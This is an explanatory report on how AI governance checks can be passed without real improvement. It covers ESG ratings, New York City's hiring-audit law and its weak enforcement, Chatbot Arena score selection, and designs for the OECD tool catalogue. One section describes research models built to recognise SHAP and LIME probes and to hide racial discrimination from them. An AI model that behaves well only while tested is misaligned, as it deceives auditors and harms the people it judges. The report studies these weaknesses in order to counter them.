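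The companies that sold their plants were also responding to pressure. Duchin and colleagues combined several sources of environmental pressure, including ESG ratings, into an index. An increase of one standard deviation in that index made a company 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9–31% more likely to close one or try to reduce its pollution. Some companies responded as intended, but more of them found an easier way to relieve the pressure. A criterion is much more likely to improve conduct if the easiest way to meet it is also a real improvement. That was true of FTSE's criteria for management systems, which a company can't sell to somebody else, but not of its criteria for pollution.

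### Europe regulates the raters

ESG rating agencies faced little regulation until the European Union's ESG Ratings Regulation began to apply on 2 July 2026. The EU's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), supervises the agencies directly, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*.

The EU's system for regulating ESG rating agencies is still in transition in late 2026. According to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*, agencies already operating on 2 January 2025 had to apply for authorisation by 2 November 2026. Those that have notified ESMA appear temporarily in its register. Small agencies can register instead of seeking authorisation and use a lighter regime for three years.

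Detailed rules were published only after the law began to apply. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) describes two sets from July, one on what agencies must disclose to the public, users and the companies they rate, and one on how they must separate ratings from their other business. The EU published rules on fines and fees in the same week.

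The regulation does not require agencies to use the same method. Some of the researchers who documented the disagreement argue that standardising ratings would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could manipulate and nobody would have much reason to improve (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023). A single official rating would stop companies from advertising only their best score, but it would also give them all the same target to game.

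Disclosing rating methods should help investors deal with differences in measurement. If they can see that one agency counts court cases and another counts resignations, they can decide which matters more. Disclosure will help less with people who never read the method. MSCI has been open about rating financial risk, but people still mistake its ratings for a measure of environmental harm.

### What applies to a catalogue of tools

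The findings on measurement are probably the most relevant to the OECD catalogue. An ESG agency chooses its indicators and applies them to many companies, so an investor can compare companies within its ratings. But companies that use a catalogue each pick their own metrics, so two that both report a fair hiring model may have measured different things, and a buyer can't compare them without knowing which metrics they used. Listing more metrics would give companies more choice and make comparison harder.

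The bias towards policies could also carry over to catalogues. A buyer who gives credit for any listed tool would reward the use of the cheapest ones, such as a code of conduct. The OECD's "validation score" for one toolkit that explains models seems to have the same weakness, because it reflects the tool's stated purpose instead of its results. The catalogue's popularity rule also tends to favour tools with well-known backers, which is probably similar to the advantage that large companies have in S&P Global's scores.

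If a buyer asked only about tests on systems a company had built itself, the company could even copy the plant sellers by getting its riskiest model from a supplier and leaving it out of the answer.

The comparison has a major limit, because companies that use the catalogue have no OECD rating to inflate. The record of ESG ratings is therefore weaker evidence of the catalogue's current effects than of what might happen if buyers or regulators began grading companies on their use of listed tools.

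The OECD also can't threaten careless users of AI with removal, because its list includes the vendors of tools, not their users. FTSE could get companies to change because they wanted to stay in its index. The OECD probably has some of the same influence over vendors, since some, such as Holistic AI, value their listings enough to advertise them. But under its published rules, the OECD threatens removal only to make vendors keep their entries up to date.

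## Can an AI system or its owner pass a listed test without improving?

Companies that sold their polluting plants got better ESG ratings although total pollution did not fall. The owner of an AI system can similarly get a good test result without improving the system. It can avoid the test, as employers in New York City have had the chance to do. It can build a system that behaves well only while being tested, as researchers did with models that deceive SHAP and LIME. It can also take the test many times and publish the best score, as AI companies have been able to do on a popular chatbot ranking.

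### Who has to take New York's test

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

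An employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, with the date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and impact ratio for each group. The impact ratio is the figure that the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. Auditors must calculate it for sex, for race and for combinations such as Black women, which guards against the fairness gerrymandering described earlier.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, explains that employers need not take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can therefore comply by publishing its numbers, however bad they are, but somebody could use them against the employer in a discrimination lawsuit.

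Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight in a decision, with 30% each for the CV and a test, so it needs an audit. The other gives all three equal weight, so it doesn't need one, although the software affects its applicants almost as much.

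### What a missing audit means

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools or decided that theirs weren't covered, and some may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports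 that some employers had stopped using the tools altogether, which is a lawful way to avoid an audit.

Some evidence also suggests that employers hide bad results. Auditors said in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have an incentive to hide bad results because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

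The auditors' accounts are better evidence for this suspicion of hiding than the scarcity of low published ratios. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers did publish unflattering numbers. Much of the difference arises because the first team counted individual ratios and the second counted whole audits. An example audit in the city's rules contains 23 ratios. If each had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of such audits would include at least one low ratio.

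### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and published the findings that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

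Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. Checking them could not reveal an employer that had published nothing. The city relies mostly on complaints to find those employers, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know about.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

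The law seems to have changed little since. In an August 2026 legal brief on AI in employment, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still named the Comptroller's audit as the notable development for New York City. They contrast the city with Illinois, which has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, so an employer there can break the law by using a tool that discriminates.

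### Audits that hardly test the tool

An employer can also commission an audit that reveals little about its software. The city lets auditors use "test data" when there aren't enough real applicants for a statistically meaningful result, and DCWP has set no requirements for this data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the audit reports used test data. In some cases, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function.

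An audit like that will nearly always look good. For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If the scores are random, about half of every large group will score above the median, so the ratios between those shares will be close to 1. The audit would not detect it if the real software rejected every woman who applied.

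Even with real scores, comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two rates is 1, meaning they are equal. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one ninth of a man's.

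Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. If a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.9. But suppose the tool also rejected 300 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 300 were women, it selected only 450 of 1,300 women, or about 35%, and the ratio drops to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such worst cases wherever they could, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

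These weaknesses can arise without dishonesty, because applicants often decline to state their race and a new tool has no past applicants to study. Some companies still drew bold conclusions from weak audits. One auditor awarded "passes" where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

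### Models that recognise the test

The weak audits in New York left the software unchanged. A dishonest developer could go further and build a system that detects the test. SHAP and LIME are vulnerable because both try to explain a decision by feeding the model altered versions of real cases. Many of the altered cases are implausible, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience, so a model can learn to tell them apart from real ones.

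LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by testing it on altered data, which can look artificial. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building models that discriminated when they received realistic data and followed a harmless rule when the data looked artificial. They tested the models on real datasets, including COMPAS, which contains records of American criminal defendants. LIME and SHAP could produce innocent-looking explanations for models that based their real decisions on race.

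Suppose a lender's model refuses loans because of race, and LIME tests it with 1,000 altered versions of one applicant's data. If the model classifies 950 of them as artificial and applies a harmless rule to those, 95% of the answers LIME summarises come from that rule. The summary is accurate, but it shows almost nothing about how the lender treats its customers.

An auditor could catch this lender by counting its real decisions. If it refuses 60% of Black applicants and 30% of similar white ones, LIME's output doesn't change those rates. New York's impact ratio is a crude measure, but it is harder to manipulate in this way than SHAP or LIME when an auditor calculates it from real applicants. An audit based on test data lacks that advantage, because a model might recognise invented applicants too.

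Researchers have kept trying to make the explanations themselves more robust. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to prevent this attack and uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as a reference. Another approach is to make the altered cases more realistic. In the earlier example of a model with two identical features, filling in missing values at random creates people whose two features differ. No such person exists in the data, so the model could detect the test. Drawing values only from matching people solves this, but SHAP then gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores.

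Slack and colleagues showed what a dishonest developer could do, but did not show that companies do it. Their result matters most when a regulator or customer accepts a seller's SHAP chart as proof of fairness.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. Anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ranking measures people's preferences rather than safety, but AI companies care a lot about their position on it.

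A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, if model A's score is d points higher than model B's, then

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time, while a lead of 17 points means about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the Arena and could choose to publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

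Publishing only the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions tested are identical, as with the company that advertised the best of its six ESG scores for water. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and a test is equally likely to give 1190 or 1210. With one test, the average result is 1200. If the company runs the test twice and publishes the higher score, it publishes 1190 only when both results are low, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average published score is 0.25 × 1190 + 0.75 × 1210 = 1205. With five tests the average is about 1209, although the model's true score is still 1200.

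Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the typical error was about 10 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

### The operators' reply

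LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it published its policy in March 2024. It also disputes how large an advantage this testing gives. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to include. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

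That estimate fits the rough figure of 20 points, since more votes mean less random error. The Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the effect of a lucky start should fade. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

The operators make another good point in *Feedback on Figure 7*, that picking the best version is different from picking the luckiest score. If one of the 27 versions gives better answers, the Arena has helped the company find it. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

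A model that voters prefer isn't necessarily better at anything else. Willison (2025) quotes a statement by the leaderboard's operators that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters, and should have made this clearer. The operators said they would add the publicly released version separately. Until then, a customer who chose Llama 4 for its ranking would have received a different version from the one people had voted for.

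Companies can also train on what the Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the ranking and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models in it.

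### What a catalogue makes easier

A catalogue of tools mainly helps a company pass without improving its model by letting it choose which results to report. To get a good result on the Arena this way, the company needs some luck or a version of the model that suits the voters. With a list of metrics, it may need neither, because two sound metrics can disagree about the same model and the company can report the more favourable one.

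Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of each are qualified. A model selects 40 men and 40 women, so its impact ratio is 1. But 36 of the selected men are qualified, and only 24 of the selected women are. A qualified man therefore has a 72% chance of selection and a qualified woman has a 48% chance, a ratio of 0.67. The company can report only the first ratio without publishing any incorrect numbers.

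New York City removed most of that choice by specifying the metric. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that employers still have some choice of data. An audit can leave out certain time periods if the summary discloses this, so an employer could drop its worst months. The OECD catalogue lets users choose both the metric and the data, and they don't have to disclose which other metrics they tried.

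The catalogue is much less useful to someone who wants to cheat on a test. SHAP and LIME are free and well known, so a dishonest developer would know about them anyway. The OECD's favourable descriptions could still make a buyer too willing to accept the output of these tools. Using the catalogue is voluntary, so nobody needs to avoid it.

None of these cases shows anybody gaming the OECD catalogue. The closest connection is Holistic AI, which advertises that the OECD accepted its bias audit for New York's law. The company carried out the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Wright and colleagues found that its published audit for Lendlease, a property company, gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity. They don't explain the gap, and Lendlease may not have had the data. One incomplete report is a poor basis for judging the company's other work,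 but anybody who relied on the listing alone would not have known that these ratios were missing.

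## Which catalogue designs would reduce the risk?

Most proposals for safer catalogues would give readers more information about each tool, including weaknesses like the missing figures in Holistic AI's audit. Kaye and Dixon make the most detailed proposals. They hold a catalogue's host responsible for ensuring that its tools are fit for purpose, and they want hosts to require thorough documentation before publishing any tool, however simple. That would be a big change for the OECD, which asks for an 80-word description and a link on its form.

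### Testing a tool before listing it

Kaye and Dixon suggest that developers and hosts test tools with the plan-do-check-act cycle from ISO 9001, a widely used family of standards for managing quality. A variant, plan-do-study-act, replaces "check" with "study" because checking tends to focus on whether a change succeeded or failed.

Suppose a company submits an imaginary tool called RatioCheck, which applies the four-fifths rule to hiring data and prints "pass" or "fail". The cycle could go like this:

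1. Plan: The company states the tool's purpose and setting, chooses test data and sets a minimum standard. RatioCheck is for a first look at American hiring data, and should fail no more than 5% of fair procedures.
2. Do: Testers run experiments and try to break the tool. They simulate two groups whose members all have a 50% chance of selection, so every "fail" is a false alarm. With 10 applicants per group, RatioCheck fails about 56% of these fair procedures. With 100 per group it fails about 11%, and with 200 about 3%.
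3. Study: Outside experts ask whether the tests were good enough. They notice that every simulation selected half the applicants. If employers select only 10%, RatioCheck fails over 40% of fair procedures even with 200 applicants per group.
4. Act: The company publishes the methods and results in language that ordinary users understand, improves the tool and starts again. It might make RatioCheck refuse to give a verdict when the numbers are too small.

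Kaye and Dixon also recommend measurement modelling, which means comparing what a metric measures with what a policy is meant to achieve. If the policy is meant to give equally qualified people equal chances, RatioCheck measures the wrong thing because it ignores qualifications, and more simulations would not reveal this.

Organisations in many industries use the plan-do-check-act cycle, but Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that nobody knows much about how well it works for AI governance tools. A company could also follow every step and still set itself an easy standard, so somebody independent has to review the plan.

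### What an entry could tell readers

Kaye and Dixon adapted the OECD's framework into a template for catalogue hosts with ten headings. Most headings cover practical matters such as cost, licensing and intended users. The important addition to the OECD's current entries would be a field for the tool's validity and reliability. The template doesn't say who should judge these or what should happen if the field is empty.

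An evidence grade would answer both questions and make readers less likely to take a listing as an endorsement. The scale could have four levels: no evidence, the maker's own tests, independent tests on real data, and a study showing that organisations that used the tool got the promised result. Each grade would have to apply to a particular use, because SHAP, for example, might deserve a good grade for finding faults in a model but a poor one for proving that the model is fair.

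If an expert needed two days to grade each tool, the 938 tools in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* in July 2025 would take one person more than eight years. Many would also get low grades, because so few researchers have tested whether such tools achieve their aims. American education officials already grade evidence on teaching methods, and one of the newest entries in the OECD catalogue is a directory with grades. It gives connectors that link AI agents to outside data a security grade from A to D, using four public checks such as whether a connector has known vulnerabilities. Judging a fairness metric is more open to argument than these checks, which have fairly definite answers.

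Listing each tool's conditions of use and known failures takes much less work, and it addresses the problem of people using methods in the wrong setting. Buyers need to know the conditions of a test, how uncertain the result is and how far it applies to them, as Crick (2026) argues in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*. An editor could write the warnings for SHAP and LIME from published research in an afternoon. Sellers have little reason to describe their tools' failures, so the catalogue's host can't rely on them to fill in this field.

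The OECD could easily disclose who submitted a tool, because its form already asks for the submitter's relation to it. The OECD entry for Aequitas calls the toolkit "intuitive and easy to use", and it would help to know whether its makers wrote that. Kaye and Dixon would also name the funders, any company that donated the tool, and whoever has authority to change its code. Disclosure helps readers spot marketing, but they can't judge a tool's quality by its maker's interests alone.

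### Challenges, expiry and withdrawal

Warnings will go out of date, so a catalogue also needs a way for people to report new problems. The OECD does not seem to have built the reporting function that Perset described to Andrews. In July 2026 the OECD offered only a general contact link, and in November the catalogue's main page had a button for submitting a tool but not for challenging one.

A catalogue could publish objections to a tool on the tool's entry, with the maker's reply and a deadline for the host's decision. Staff may act on complaints they receive privately, but other readers can't see those complaints or find out whether anybody answered them. A public channel would also make somebody responsible for acting on criticism. The host would need to moderate it, since competitors could file bogus objections and sellers could threaten to sue over real ones. There is precedent for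 this in software security, which has used public reports of flaws for years.

Expiry dates would help with methods that nobody formally challenges. The OECD's two-year rule requires only an update. A better rule would require new evidence, or at least a check of research published since the last review. Volunteers who maintain free software might not have time for that, so it would be fairer to let the grade expire but keep the entry, marked "unreviewed".

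Experience with New York's yearly bias audits and with security certificates suggests that a deadline prompts another review but can't ensure that the review is thorough.

When a host removes a method, it should leave a public record. Suppose the OECD deleted RatioCheck because it was misleading. An employer that already used it might never find out, or might find a dead link and assume that the maker had stopped updating the page. A record with the date, the reason and a suggested replacement would help the employer and other catalogues that had copied the entry. NIST publicly advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and FTSE named the companies it removed from its index, so both public and commercial bodies can do this. The main drawback is probably arguments with the owners of withdrawn tools.

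### Why stricter vetting can backfire

Hosts could instead keep weak tools out. This makes each listing more informative, but it also gives buyers a reason to stop checking for themselves.

Suppose developers submit 200 tools, and half of them work. An open catalogue lists them all. Buyers who know this run their own tests, which catch 80% of the bad tools and reject none of the good ones. That leaves 120 tools, 20 of which (17%) are bad.

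Suppose the host vets the tools and admits 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The list then has 90 good tools and 30 bad ones, so 25% are bad. If buyers keep testing, only 6 bad tools get past them. If they trust the list and stop testing, they do worse than they did with no vetting.

Very strict vetting keeps most bad tools out of a catalogue, even if no buyer tests anything. If the host reviews 100 good tools and 100 bad ones, it might admit 70 of the good tools and 5 of the bad. Only about 7% of the listed tools would then be bad, but the catalogue would leave out 30 good ones.

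Whether vetting helps depends on what buyers would do without it. A small company that can't test tools gains from any vetting, because it would otherwise choose from an open list on which half the tools are bad. A bank with its own specialists could be worse off with light vetting if its managers decided they no longer needed the specialists. The worst arrangement is probably a host that promises vetting but does little, because buyers become less careful without getting much protection. The OECD runs this risk by promising to vet submissions.

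Vetting also changes who gets listed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. A large supplier can spread that cost over thousands of customers, while a start-up may have ten. Free tools such as SHAP may have nobody to pay the fee. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit therefore wants entry requirements for accreditation that ensure quality without shutting out new firms, which could bring better techniques. This aim is sensible, but it leaves open where to set the requirements.

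A place on a strict list is also worth more, so companies will try harder to get one. That can be useful, since the threat of exclusion from FTSE4Good got companies to improve their environmental management. But it can also encourage gaming, and testing applicants doesn't guarantee quality, as the payment card industry's approved scanners showed.

### Why Britain started with people

The British government faced this dilemma in its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance. It considered certifying the people who do assurance work, the processes they use (such as bias audits), and the firms that employ them. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

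The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose to start by certifying people. It thought that certifying processes would be slow and expensive for small firms, and complicated because assurance firms combine processes differently for each client. Experts also still disagree about good practice, so a certificate might risk "inferring consensus where it does not exist". Certification would also make it harder for a firm to change its methods. Accrediting firms would be difficult too, because there were few standards to judge them against and they offered very different services.

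Qualified people are more adaptable than a certified procedure. A good auditor will know that a SHAP chart doesn't prove fairness, however a catalogue describes it. Research for the department by the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors also have to judge a system's effects on society, which a fixed procedure does badly.

But clients would still pay their auditors, and a client in a hurry could look for a qualified one who asks few questions. Training could also become rigid and outdated, as a list of tools can. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that practitioners may miss risks and fall behind the technology if the field defines its core knowledge too rigidly.

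The roadmap did not create a qualification immediately. The department thought it was too early for a regulated professional body and planned a group of experts to prepare for one. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. One reason it gave for acting was that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The roadmap leaves out that this figure, from Kaye and Dixon, includes tools that only mention a disputed method.

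The expert group started work in June 2026. The professional body BCS leads it, and its members include UKAS and the British Standards Institution, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The group has an initial term of one year to work on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and an account of the information auditors need from developers. A voluntary code is a modest start, since an auditor who breaks it may face no penalty.

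In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that had written the roadmap. Most of its work went to a new business department, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. Narayan, who had spoken for the government when the expert group was launched, stayed on as AI minister and now attends cabinet. But Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found that responsibility for AI was split between several parts of government. The business department oversees adoption, a unit under the prime minister oversees the AI Security Institute, and the culture department oversees a team that builds AI tools for government. It was unclear how much of this the AI minister would control. One consultant told Ball that he did not expect to get any work done before September or October.

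According to Crick, the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for measurement standards, asked in September for evidence on which AI testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should tackle first. The centre is part of the £11 million fund. The fund's first round of applications was due in spring 2026, but techUK's *One year on* (2026), an invitation to a September meeting, still listed what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications" as a discussion topic. The code and the skills framework were also unfinished, and no professional body existed to enforce them. It is therefore too early to know whether starting with people improves audits.

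According to the same invitation, purchasing teams increasingly make AI governance a condition of contracts. If so, buyers may choose their own checklist before the experts finish.

### Separate the directory from the approved list

Different lists could have different levels of vetting. A host could keep an open directory for people looking for ideas, and a different body could publish a short list of tools that had passed tests for a named purpose. The British government had planned something partly similar before the roadmap. DSIT proposed an online platform as a "one-stop-shop" for information about assurance, and treated the quality of assurance firms as a separate project.

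If a catalogue keeps its directory separate from its list of approved tools, a reader who finds a tool only in the directory can see that nobody has approved it. New tools can enter the directory within days, and small firms can be found there without paying for an assessment. The approving body can concentrate on a few uses where mistakes do the most harm, such as hiring.

The approved list would be short and official, so buyers would probably copy it into contracts, as they did with the OWASP Top 10. From the start, the approving body would therefore need secret test data, a budget for retesting, and authority to remove a tool quickly. Without those, an approved list would probably do more harm than the open directory, because it would give buyers a better reason to trust weak tools.

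The OECD has said it can't vet every tool, so it is a poor candidate to run the approved list. It could improve the directory now by adding warnings and showing who submitted each tool, but adding evidence grades would take longer.

### One entry, before and after

RatioCheck shows what a reader would gain. The "before" column imitates the style and content of existing OECD entries, and both columns are imaginary.

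| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Disclaimer at the foot of the page | "Listed, not approved", beside the name |
| Description | Easy-to-use software that detects bias and supports fair hiring | Divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and prints "pass" at 0.8 or above |
| Source | Not stated | Built, sold and submitted by the same company |
| Suitable use | Not stated | First look at American hiring data with at least 200 applicants per group and about half selected |
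| Unsuitable use | Not stated | Proof of legal compliance, fraud detection, medical tests |
| Known failures | Not stated | Fails 56% of fair procedures with 10 applicants per group. Ignores qualifications |
| Evidence | Not stated | Maker's own tests on simulated data. No study of whether users discriminate less |
| Challenges | Not shown | One open: does not test combinations such as Black women. Reply due in 30 days |
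| Date | Uploaded November 2026 | Evidence grade expires November 2028 |
| User reports | None | None |

The company could still advertise that the OECD had listed RatioCheck, but a customer who opened the redesigned entry would quickly see how little the listing meant. An employer with 30 applicants would learn that the tool was unsuitable, and an auditor would know to ask about qualifications.

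Many people won't read all of the new, longer entry, so the status, the unsuitable uses and the evidence grade should appear at the top and in search results. Even then, buyers would get the same answer as before if their purchasing questionnaires asked only whether a supplier uses a listed tool. They would need to ask a different question, such as "What evidence supports this tool for our use?"
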